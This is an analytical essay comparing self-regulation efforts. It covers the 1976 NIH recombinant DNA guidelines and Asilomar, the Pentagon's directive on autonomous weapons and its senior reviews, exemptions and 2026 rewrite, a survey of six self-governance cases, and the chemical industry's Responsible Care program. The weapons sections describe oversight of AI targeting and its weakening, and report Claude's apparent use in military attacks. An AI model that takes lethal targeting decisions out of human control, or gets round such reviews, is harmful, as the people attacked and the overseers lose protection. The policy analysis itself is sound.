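The NIH (1976) issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976, and applied them at once to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They assigned each permitted experiment with *E. coli* a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment, as Singer (1977) explained in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*.

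| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | Extra precautions, for example against releasing droplets into the air |
| P3 | Safety cabinets and a laboratory kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated facility with air locks, protective clothing and showers |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the human gut |
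| EK2 | A weakened strain and vector, with at most 1 in 100 million surviving outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals or people |

The guidelines gave researchers a reason to find out what DNA they were handling, because they could use less strict containment if it proved harmless. The quickest way to clone a chicken gene, for example, was a "shotgun" experiment, in which the researcher cut up all of the chicken's DNA, put the fragments into bacteria and looked for the right colony. Some fragments might contain a hidden virus, so the guidelines required P3 and EK2 containment. A researcher who first purified the gene to 99 percent and showed that the sample contained no harmful genes could lower either requirement by one step. A colony from the shotgun experiment could move down to P2 and EK1 once the researcher had thoroughly examined it and found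 it harmless.

The guidelines were much stricter for DNA from humans and other primates. A shotgun experiment on it required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. As of January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so these experiments could be done only in one of the few P4 facilities. The guidelines also prohibited six kinds of experiment for the time being, including any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

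The lead researcher on a project was mainly responsible for following the rules. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazard and certify that they had suitable facilities, and a biohazard committee at their institution could check the equipment. NIH reviewers then considered the safety plan along with the science. Much of this checking happened before NIH funded the work rather than during the experiment.

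### Why the scientists did it

Berg's conduct is the best evidence that fear of harm was a real motive. Berg shelved the SV40 experiment about two and a half years before the public letter, when the only pressure came from a few colleagues, and lost the lead in gene cloning as a result. The fear was reasonable by the standards of the time. Two scientists at the National Cancer Institute had proposed in 1969 that all vertebrates might carry the genes of cancer-causing viruses, which would mean a random piece of animal DNA could be dangerous. At an earlier Asilomar meeting in January 1973, on the hazards of tumor viruses, Berg said that failing to at least look for the limits of the danger would be playing Russian roulette. Francis Black of Yale disagreed, telling the same meeting that even five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research could save.

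Fear of harm explains who started the process, but other motives mattered more when a large group had to agree. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg asking to speak at the 1975 meeting, explained on its last evening the lawsuits that scientists and their institutions might face if recombinant DNA hurt someone. Many of the scientists found the talk frightening, and Grace reports that it encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. Participants and critics also agree that many scientists wanted to keep outsiders from regulating them. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* quotes participants who feared "heavy legislation" if the meeting could not agree on strict rules, and who saw the guidelines as probably the quickest way back to research. These scientists were trying to pre-empt regulation, but that doesn't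 show that the fear of an accident was insincere.

Self-interest could also distort scientists' judgments of risk without anyone noticing. Berg, Watson and Singer all said that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. Stanley Falkow, who studied plasmids, complained that virologists dominated the discussions and that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms.

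The organizers deliberately kept the agenda narrow. David Baltimore opened the 1975 conference by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and the military use of recombinant DNA. The organizers had considered but decided against inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who proposed talking about eugenics and about who should control the direction of research. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, objected that the participants had considered only the hazards of experiments they wanted to do themselves and had ignored commercial uses and misuse. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, added that the meeting lacked Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat.

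Baltimore replied that the participants were already fully occupied with what was possible at the time. He and Berg thought the conference succeeded because it kept to questions that scientists could answer. They were probably right about what made agreement possible, since the organizers barely expected agreement even on laboratory safety. Leaving out weapons may also have mattered less than it seems. One of the working groups recommended banning military uses by treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention came into force on March 26, 1975, a month after the meeting, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) pointed out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

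The silence about commercial interests is harder to defend. Berg knew about Stanford's patent application and worried that publicity about it would derail the talks on safety. Robert Helling had worked with Cohen and Boyer and disputed the list of inventors. He asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar, but Cohen refused to discuss it. Most participants were therefore judging the risks of a technique without knowing that some of their colleagues' universities hoped to license it.

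### Whether the limits stopped anything

Scientists observed the 1974 pause for about seven months, although many had protested and nobody could enforce it. Grace also found that everyone complied, and notes that scientists had important experiments on hold. The pause therefore constrained their research, but it was short, covered only two types of experiment, and had a conference planned for the end of it.

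The guidelines were a harder test because they lasted for years and competition was growing. Their clearest effect was on the race to clone the gene for human insulin. Boyer had founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976, and Howard Goodman at UCSF and Walter Gilbert at Harvard were competing for the same gene. Taking the gene from human DNA required a P4 laboratory. Boyer was reluctant to work in one, so in February 1977 he hired two chemists to build an artificial insulin gene instead. The artificial gene was safer because it contained none of the unknown fragments of natural DNA that the guidelines' strict containment levels were meant for. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

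Other researchers broke the rules. Axel Ullrich, a junior researcher in Goodman's laboratory, began cloning the rat insulin gene in January 1977 with a plasmid called pBR322. He believed the NIH had cleared it, but it still lacked final certification. The laboratory discovered the mistake on February 4 but kept working with the clones until early March, and destroyed them only later. The group then published an insulin experiment that it said used a different, certified plasmid. Some people suspected the experiment had not happened as described, because the group had finished it only three weeks after the NIH certified that plasmid. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in the same period wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

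The first mistake may have been innocent, but it was not innocent to continue for a month after discovering it. The NIH could punish a violation by withholding money only once it learned of the violation, and this one came out through rumors and a university inquiry rather than an inspection.

Federal funding still gave the guidelines a wide reach. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the government's energy research agency had applied them to their own grantees. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), a committee of federal agencies got all its members to require compliance from the researchers they funded. The guidelines were never law, but almost every university biologist depended on one of these agencies for funding. British competitors had little advantage, since their government had drawn up similar guidelines, although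 these prohibited no experiments outright.

### Private firms, Congress and Cambridge

The guidelines did not apply to companies that funded their own research. The historian Susan Wright found that unregulated private research was one of three main objections to the draft guidelines in 1976. The others were that experiments were multiplying before anyone understood the risks, and that the public had too little say. The federal bills of 1977 could have extended the rules to companies, but none passed.

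The guidelines probably helped defeat the bills by giving legislators a working alternative. But Cohen also campaigned against legislation, and Berg later thought that people lost interest in banning the research when they saw that it could make money. It is therefore hard to say how much the scientists' own restraint contributed to the bills' defeat.

Stanford's patent offered another way to control companies. Cohen said in 1976 that the university would require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi is skeptical, arguing that the race for insulin provides little evidence that anyone regulated the technique effectively. Grace's study found that companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives and more money for safety. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since Yi's main example of a violation comes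 from a university laboratory whose members were racing a company.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, restricted recombinant DNA research, though Congress would not. In June 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, saw a newspaper article about Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory in the city. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how he turned a question about research policy into one about public health. At hearings he asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities, and what would go down its drains. The city council halted recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and Krimsky.

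The board reported in January 1977 that the research could continue under rules stricter than the NIH's. The council then passed an ordinance that banned P4 work, made the NIH guidelines compulsory in the city and set up a committee to oversee the universities' biohazard committees. (The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to state that no local controls became law.) Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city had forbidden research that the NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow space at MIT and elsewhere until their laboratory was ready, and Gilbert took important cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare research center. The city's health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, had little sympathy. He thought researchers who lacked organisms safe enough for their experiments had a good reason to create some.

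### Why the rules loosened

The NIH relaxed the guidelines from late 1978 into the early 1980s, starting with work on the DNA of higher organisms. By 2015, according to Grace, they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. The change can be read as scientists learning that they had overestimated a danger, or as a safety rule weakening once there was money to be made.

The scientists had announced in advance that they would loosen the rules if the evidence allowed it. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that protection should be greatest at the beginning and change with assessments of the risk, and the 1976 guidelines called for a review at least once a year. Biologists then discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms. An animal cell removes them from its working copy of a gene before making a protein, but bacteria lack the machinery to do so.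 A random animal gene in *E. coli* would therefore probably produce nothing, which greatly weakened the case for strict rules on shotgun experiments.

Commercial pressure was growing in the same months. After Genentech's insulin result in September 1978, Eli Lilly signed a contract with the company. Yi found that by the late 1970s, complaints about how regulations and patents affected scientific competition were drowning out worries about safety. Scheffler attributes the relaxation of federal rules partly to the Reagan administration's enthusiasm for deregulation.

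The order of events suggests that the guidelines were first relaxed because of learning. Reagan took office in 1981, more than two years after the relaxation began. Genentech had the least to gain from it, because it had already found a way around the restrictions on natural DNA, and looser rules would mainly have helped its competitors. Deregulation and commercial interest could easily have affected how quickly the guidelines were relaxed after that. Not all the evidence was reassuring, since the weakened bacteria that the guidelines relied on turned out to be hardier than their designers had believed.

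Scientists now widely agree that the research was fairly safe, so the NIH moved the rules in the right direction. We can't infer from this how carefully it weighed the evidence at the time, and many of its expert advisers worked in the field. A committee with no stake in the research might have reached the same decision, but the public would have had more reason to trust it.

### Who gained

The restrictions did not protect the laboratories that had led the field. Berg's laboratory lost its lead, and Goodman's had to destroy its first successful clones. Having a suitable building did help, and Harvard biologists asked their colleagues at MIT for space. But a start-up benefited most, partly because the rules had pushed it towards using artificial genes. The patents on that method became fundamental to the biotechnology industry.

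Companies in Massachusetts later found regulation useful. When Biogen looked for a site in Cambridge in 1980, it learned that the council had accidentally repealed the 1977 ordinance two years earlier. Biogen worked with the city to restore it. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to applying for a new permit every year because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building. In April 1981, the council passed a revised ordinance that required an annual inspection instead of a yearly permit application.

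Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried to do without such rules and fared worse. It proposed a laboratory in neighboring Somerville, which had no ordinance, and gave up after some 200 residents came to a meeting and the city refused a permit. It then met organized opposition in Boston and moved to Cambridge in 1982. The industry concluded that local rules helped companies, and in the early 1990s its state association began offering towns a model ordinance. Banks and landlords asked Cambridge for proof that a company had passed the city's review. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA.

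This is a form of lock-in, though it only partly locked in safety. Dropping the ordinances would have undermined lenders' and neighbors' confidence in the companies, while keeping them meant little more than fees and inspections. However, towns based their rules on the NIH guidelines, which had become much weaker, so mostly the permit and inspection requirements survived. There is no sign that the ordinances kept new firms out, since the area now has the densest concentration of biotechnology companies in the world.

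### Asilomar as a model

Scientists have tried to repeat Asilomar for climate engineering, synthetic biology and human embryo editing, and a 2017 conference at the same site produced principles for AI. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that this approach lets the people who develop a technology define the debate about it, while the public and regulators can only react. Many of the original organizers also came to doubt the model. At a follow-up meeting in 2000, which also included philosophers, historians and lawyers, participants agreed that it no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become too polarized for consensus, and commercial interests had undermined the scientists' claim to govern themselves.

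Berg continued to defend the original conference, arguing that scientists won public trust by raising the alarm themselves and letting journalists watch. But the conditions were unusually favorable. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspected that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today because the field was small then and has since faced more competition and commercial pressure. Biologists also had a dominant funder that was willing to make their recommendations conditions of its grants.

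Grace also considers how well the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. In Grace's example, organisms escape about once a month and the precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would remove half the harm if the organisms caused brief stomach aches, but would delay disaster by only about a month if a single outbreak would devastate civilization. The scientists could have prohibited more experiments, and their record in 1974 suggests that they might have done so for some. Grace was less sure that they would have shut down most of the field on a mere suspicion of serious danger, because many wanted to get back to work and many believed that nobody should restrict science at all.

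## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Department of Defense wrote the directive and also decides which weapons it covers and what its terms mean. Unlike the biologists' guidelines, it has no outside enforcer, so if it has restrained anyone, the reasons must be mostly internal.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

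The Department of Defense's 2023 directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who chooses the target. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a model of aircraft. A pilot who sends a missile after four bombers on a radar screen is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, but the missile would be autonomous if the pilot sent it to find any bomber of that model.

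The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous even if software finds, tracks and identifies targets, ranks them, suggests them to an operator, times the shot and steers the weapon, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to attack. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system.

Some analysts think the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is outdated. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor feeds and picks targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and Just Security also calls for updated definitions. NOTUS cited reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target.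 But if a person approved each attack, however quickly, none of them involved an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that this does not require manual control. A person can exercise all of the required judgment before launch, by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

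### Two weapons in the procedure

The Navy's Phalanx, a large Gatling gun, is autonomous but exempt from senior review. It has defended ships against missiles and aircraft since 1980, and recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. A person normally controls it directly. If more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode, which engages them faster than a human could.

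In that mode Phalanx meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, but it meets every condition of an exemption. An operator supervises it and can stop it, it fires at equipment, not people, and it defends a crewed ship against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. Other exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, and non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons (such as jammers) used against equipment. Developers must still test an exempt weapon and put it through a legal review. The directive also calls for documenting why the weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding.

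In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that would probably need senior review. A pilot launches an air-to-air missile where jamming has cut off communications. The missile turns on its seeker, looks for a target with a computer vision algorithm and flies at what it finds, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz used the example to show that human judgment can precede a launch, but did not work out how the directive would classify the missile. It would be semi-autonomous if the pilot had chosen a particular enemy aircraft, but autonomous if it was launched to find any aircraft of a certain type. In the second case, no exemption from review would apply, because the missile is lethal and no operator supervises it in flight.

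The missile's sponsors could research it, build prototypes and experiment with them without senior review. They would need approval only before formal development, which begins roughly when the technology has matured and a preliminary design exists. They would send their request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, who would have to approve it along with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A working group of lawyers, testers and military staff would help the three officials.

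The reviewers would check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and resists tampering and hacking. They would also want a test plan, a preliminary legal review and a plan for following the department's ethical principles for AI. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator. This missile cannot contact an operator, so its designers would have to show that it reliably breaks off its attack.

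For the review before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the one for research as a reviewer, and the sponsors have to show results instead of plans. Among other things, they must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions with an enemy taking countermeasures, trained its operators, and proved that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. If the reviewers refuse approval at either stage, the directive's flow chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field the system.

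The missile would need both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets changed enough to fall outside the original approval. Officials would have to judge, for example, whether retraining the seeker to recognize ships was a substantial change. Retraining it on better pictures of the same aircraft would be harder to judge. Officials could face such questions often, because AI developers update their software constantly.

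Any of the four senior officials can ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts.

### Why the department wrote it

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. The directive's stated aim was to make failures less likely and less harmful, particularly those that lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or things nobody meant to attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, a note on the new policy, picked out jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations from the directive's list of possible causes.

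The directive was not meant to keep machines out of combat. In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, had urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". The 2023 text also explains that minimizing failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by "never engaging targets". The directive gave program managers an official route to approval for autonomous weapons, which is useful in a bureaucracy where people don't want to be blamed for going first.

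Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, gives several reasons for the 2023 version besides the ten-year rule. Advocacy groups seemed to think the department was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were forbidden. The war in Ukraine had shown that jamming can cut off remotely piloted drones, which makes weapons that need no radio link more valuable. Weapons that had been science fiction in 2012 were becoming possible. The department had also adopted AI principles and created a chief AI office, and neither was in the old text. Officials expected to keep revising the policy as AI matured, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

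Horowitz also credits the directive with two benefits to the military. The first is that a demanding review can give troops confidence in a weapon that chooses its own targets, which they might otherwise hesitate to use. The second is that the directive, together with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, offers a model to countries still deciding on their own policies. The declaration is a set of nonbinding commitments that the United States began promoting in 2023.

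These explanations come from people with a stake in the policy, but they are not especially flattering. Horowitz argues that the directive helps the military adopt a dangerous technology rather than holding it back.

An army also has a selfish reason to want reliable weapons, since an unreliable one may kill its own soldiers or miss the enemy. The Pentagon resembles businesses that pay more for a safer AI model because they would bear the cost of a failure. The incentive is weaker when the victims are foreign civilians, but it remains because an ally may react to their deaths. In a letter of June 12, 2026, reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace because of an accident. He added that an adversary might trigger one by manipulating a hastily fielded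 system.

The Pentagon is unlikely to have issued the directive to raise rivals' costs, since the directive binds no foreign army. A more plausible motive is to pre-empt a treaty against autonomous weapons, which campaigners and many governments want.

### The critics and the treaty

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic have criticized the directive, arguing that it may make autonomous weapons easier to develop. The text partly supports this criticism. It bans nothing and provides a route to approval, and the 2023 revision widened the exemptions. The 2012 exemption for supervised defensive systems covered only the defense of crewed platforms and installations, and the revision added the defense of drones and uncrewed vessels.

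Horowitz is unlikely to dispute this description, having written that the policy enables the development of such weapons while ensuring that they work. The disagreement is about whether a reliable autonomous weapon is acceptable. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The US government has consistently opposed that phrase because, Horowitz explains, it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have, let alone unguided ones. In Horowitz's view, the AI-guided missile differs from today's radar-guided missiles only in having a smarter seeker, and an accountable commander has authorized both.

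That is a fair objection to the slogan, since nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight, but it is less convincing as a defense of the missile. A gunner decides where a shell will land, while the missile's software may select which aircraft to destroy. Because of this difference, the directive requires two extra reviews by some of the department's most senior officials.

The United States has consistently resisted a treaty. At United Nations talks in Geneva in December 2021, an American official rejected a legally binding instrument and proposed a nonbinding code of conduct instead. We can infer little from this about why the Pentagon wrote its directive. A developer trying to pre-empt regulation would act this way, but a military that wanted these weapons would also oppose a treaty, even if it had no directive.

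The timing also makes it less likely that the Pentagon originally wrote the directive to pre-empt a campaign for a ban. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, their first major call for a ban, on November 19, 2012, two days before the directive took effect. A department-wide policy takes months to draft and clear, so Scharre's group must have started work before there was much of a campaign. The directive probably became useful in treaty talks later.

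### Whether it stopped anything

The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet gone through senior review. It has since declined to comment on particular systems, and DefenseScoop described it in 2026 as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive. The public therefore cannot count the approvals, refusals or waivers. The biologists' pause was much easier to check, because everyone in the field knew who was working on what.

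The written rules probably burdened the department little, at least in the early years. They exempted the autonomous weapons it already relied on, such as Phalanx, and the guided missiles that make up much of its arsenal. The weapons they did cover were mostly beyond the technology of 2012. Horowitz also argues that the reviews only collect requirements that every weapon has to meet anyway. A missile that could not be used lawfully, for example, would fail its ordinary legal review before any under secretary had to refuse it. If that is right, the reviews add only paperwork, delay and work for senior officials.

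The directive's reputation may have restrained people more than its text did. Horowitz describes three myths inside the department: that the directive bans autonomous weapons, that it requires a human in the loop for every use of force, and that it limits research and prototypes. He believes these myths created "imaginary — and then real — barriers", because people avoided projects they expected the bureaucracy to block.

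Officials who expect a weapon to be rejected may never submit it for review. Suppose a new weapon would be worth 10 to the office proposing it, and preparing for senior review would take effort valued at 2. An official who puts the chance of approval at 10 percent expects a return of 1, less than the effort required, and drops the idea. One who puts it at 80 percent expects 8 and applies. If every official were as pessimistic as the first, the department would truthfully report that it had never reviewed a weapon, even with the same rule and the same reviewers.

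Nobody has publicly named a project that ended this way, and Horowitz gives no example. He also wants the military to adopt autonomy faster, which gives him a reason to emphasize needless obstacles. Still, the claim fits the account of leaders who treated the review as a barrier, and the fact that Gregory Allen had to correct senior officers in 2022.

Restraint based on a misunderstanding is fragile because correcting the misunderstanding can end it. The 2023 revision was partly an attempt to correct the misunderstandings, and Horowitz wrote the 2025 article because that attempt had not fully worked. If the misunderstandings were holding projects back, correcting them loosened the limit without anyone deciding to loosen it. The department would have had to explain dropping a formal ban to Congress and its allies, but no ban existed, so nobody has to account for the change.

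### The 2026 rewrite

By 2026 the restriction had become harder to keep. The military was preparing for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific in which it could not count on its communications, and officials wanted large numbers of cheap drones. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" fighting force. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statement that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

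The presidential memorandum of June 5, which followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. In the memorandum, the White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and complained that competitors were using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The update must be consistent with a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and the department must review the directive every year after that.

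The order does not require a weaker directive. The same policy calls for rigorous testing and for reliable, controllable AI systems, and it keeps commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. It neither protects the senior review nor requires Hegseth to abolish it. Horowitz told NOTUS that the possible changes were not a major concern because the military would put reliability first in any weapon it fielded. A yearly review also makes sense for software that changes so fast. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expected any AI policy to be outdated within six months.

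Gallego was less trusting and asked Hegseth what analysis supported the "compressed" timetable. The memorandum cites no new evidence that autonomous weapons are safer than people had feared, whereas biologists had such evidence about their own work when the NIH relaxed its guidelines. The memorandum's argument for change is based on what AI can now do and what rivals are doing, so if the new directive is looser, competition will be a better explanation than new evidence of safety.

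The department has meanwhile weakened part of the oversight that the directive depends on. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic testing and checks whether weapons under the office's oversight have met them. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 in May 2025. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects in a fast-track acquisition program. Not all of these are autonomous weapons, but the office's staff warned that the armed services could use such programs to avoid legally required tests. The directive requires testing however the department buys a weapon, but that requirement has little effect if nobody checks the results.

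The directive also requires that autonomous weapons using AI comply with the department's ethical principles. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines for weapons and projects with AI capabilities (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects surveyed included weapons for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage.

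The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. As of early December there was no public sign of a new directive, so the 2023 version is apparently still in force. The department could have finished a rewrite without publishing it, though a fiscal 2024 law requires it to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change.

The Pentagon has not waited for new rules before reorganizing. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that aims to have the command operating in an initial form by October 1, 2027. The command's mission is to build uncrewed forces rapidly and at scale, so the delay of a senior review will probably matter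 more to it than it did to anyone in 2012.

### Congress takes an interest

Congress can stop a future secretary from rewriting the rules, which nobody inside the department can do. It began by requiring the briefings on changes to the directive and annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defense act for fiscal 2026 added that the department must notify the defense committees of any waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. From these reports, the committees should know whether the review has ever stopped anything, even if the public does not. They cannot veto an approval or a waiver, but they can hold hearings and cut a program's funding.

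In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, which would make the department's existing review a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. But it would also set criteria for testing, create a repository for data on failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Most of the language came from a bill by two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

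The draft also tries to specify what human judgment requires. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack, have fail-safes that permit manual control, and record how they selected their targets. An inspector could check most of these requirements, but could not check whether a weapon allows "appropriate levels" of human judgment.

Read literally, these requirements are stricter than the directive. The AI-guided missile could pass the Pentagon's review as long as it aborted when it could not complete its mission. Under the Senate's language, its sponsors would also have to explain how an operator could supervise it or take control after launch, even though it is designed to work without communications. The department might answer that control before launch is enough. Whether that answer succeeded would depend heavily on the final wording, and if it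 failed, the law would block a weapon that the directive allows.

A statute would do more than anything the department has done itself to make the review harder to drop (*D*). The president could no longer remove the review with a 90-day order, and a secretary who ignored it would be breaking the law. Horowitz, though relaxed about the rewrite, told NOTUS that a law on the human role in decisions to use force was a place "where Congress could make a difference". Enforcement would still depend heavily on the department's own testers. The committee gave the operational testing office a central role in the same year that the Pentagon proposed, in its budget request, to cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

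None of this appears to be law yet. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the Senate committee finished six days later. By September the watchdog group POGO was calling the bill almost done. The Senate committee's draft also provided for a command for robotics and autonomous systems, but in its November 30 memo the Pentagon still planned to discuss legislation for its new command with Congress by the end of December. That suggests the bill had not been enacted when the memo was written. Under the memo, the defense secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not provide the legislation.

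## Comparisons across industries: when self-regulation reduced harm

The biologists' guidelines and the Pentagon's directive differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered. More cases would help, and so would data on a whole industry in which some companies joined a self-regulation program and others didn't.

### Six attempts at self-governance

In an informal comparison posted online, a summer research fellow looked for past cases in which private actors worked together to reduce a technology's risks with little government involvement. The fellow collected 20 leads by searching the internet, skimming the literature and asking colleagues, then spent an hour or two on each. The fellow rated each lead 5, 3 or 1 on whether companies or academics led the effort, whether it dealt with harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. The second criterion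 counted half as much as the others. Seven cases seemed reasonably similar to AI development, but the fellow dropped one for lack of information.

The remaining six were Asilomar, the physicists' attempt to keep nuclear research secret in 1939 and 1940, biology journals' attempts to restrict dangerous papers, and efforts in synthetic biology, synthetic DNA manufacturing and nanotechnology. The fellow judged Asilomar and the physicists' secrecy the most successful.

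Five conditions seemed to make self-regulation more likely. First, the danger was easy to see, as it was for physicists just before a war. The nanotechnology effort had no comparable alarm and failed. Second, the government looked ready to step in. Third, the field was small or a few firms dominated it, as in synthetic DNA, where four companies controlled 80 percent of the market. Fourth, gatekeepers helped, such as journals that could refuse a paper or drug companies that pressed their DNA suppliers to screen customers. Fifth, scientists with strong reputations gave their support.

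The physicists managed without one of these conditions, since no government was threatening to regulate them. In early 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, Leo Szilard realized that it might make a bomb possible and asked colleagues in several countries to keep their results from Germany. At first this failed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published measurements that spring suggesting a chain reaction could work. More physicists agreed as the war became more serious. Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and the National Academy of Sciences, with the journals' support, organized a system to review and withhold sensitive papers.

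The carbon measurement was valuable because it showed that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, who had tested less pure graphite, relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them, because the German project had other problems. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. In 1942 he noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

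The physicists' limit on publication changed what they did, since Fermi would otherwise have published. But it was a success for coordination more than for safety, because it was meant to keep a weapon from an enemy, and some of the people who followed it went on to build the weapon themselves.

Six cases can't show which of the five conditions matters. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so at least 26 combinations are missing. The most successful efforts had nearly all the conditions at once, and most of the cases come from biology. The fellow also looked only at efforts that somebody had made, so we don't know how often all five conditions were present but nobody tried. The conditions are meant to explain why people organize, not whether their efforts reduce harm. In synthetic DNA, for example, manufacturers agreed on standards for screening orders,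 but the official guidance that followed was weaker than either private standard.

### Who joined Responsible Care

The American chemical industry offers much better evidence. About 1,500 companies made chemicals in the United States in the 1990s, and only 130 to 160 of them took part in Responsible Care, the program the industry set up after the Bhopal disaster. Researchers can therefore compare participants with other chemical companies that faced the same laws and public.

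The Chemical Manufacturers Association created the program in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but decided by how much, and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company also graded its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for poor performance.

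In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a facility of a given size and product type would normally release. A facility that released more than this counted as dirty, and a company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size.

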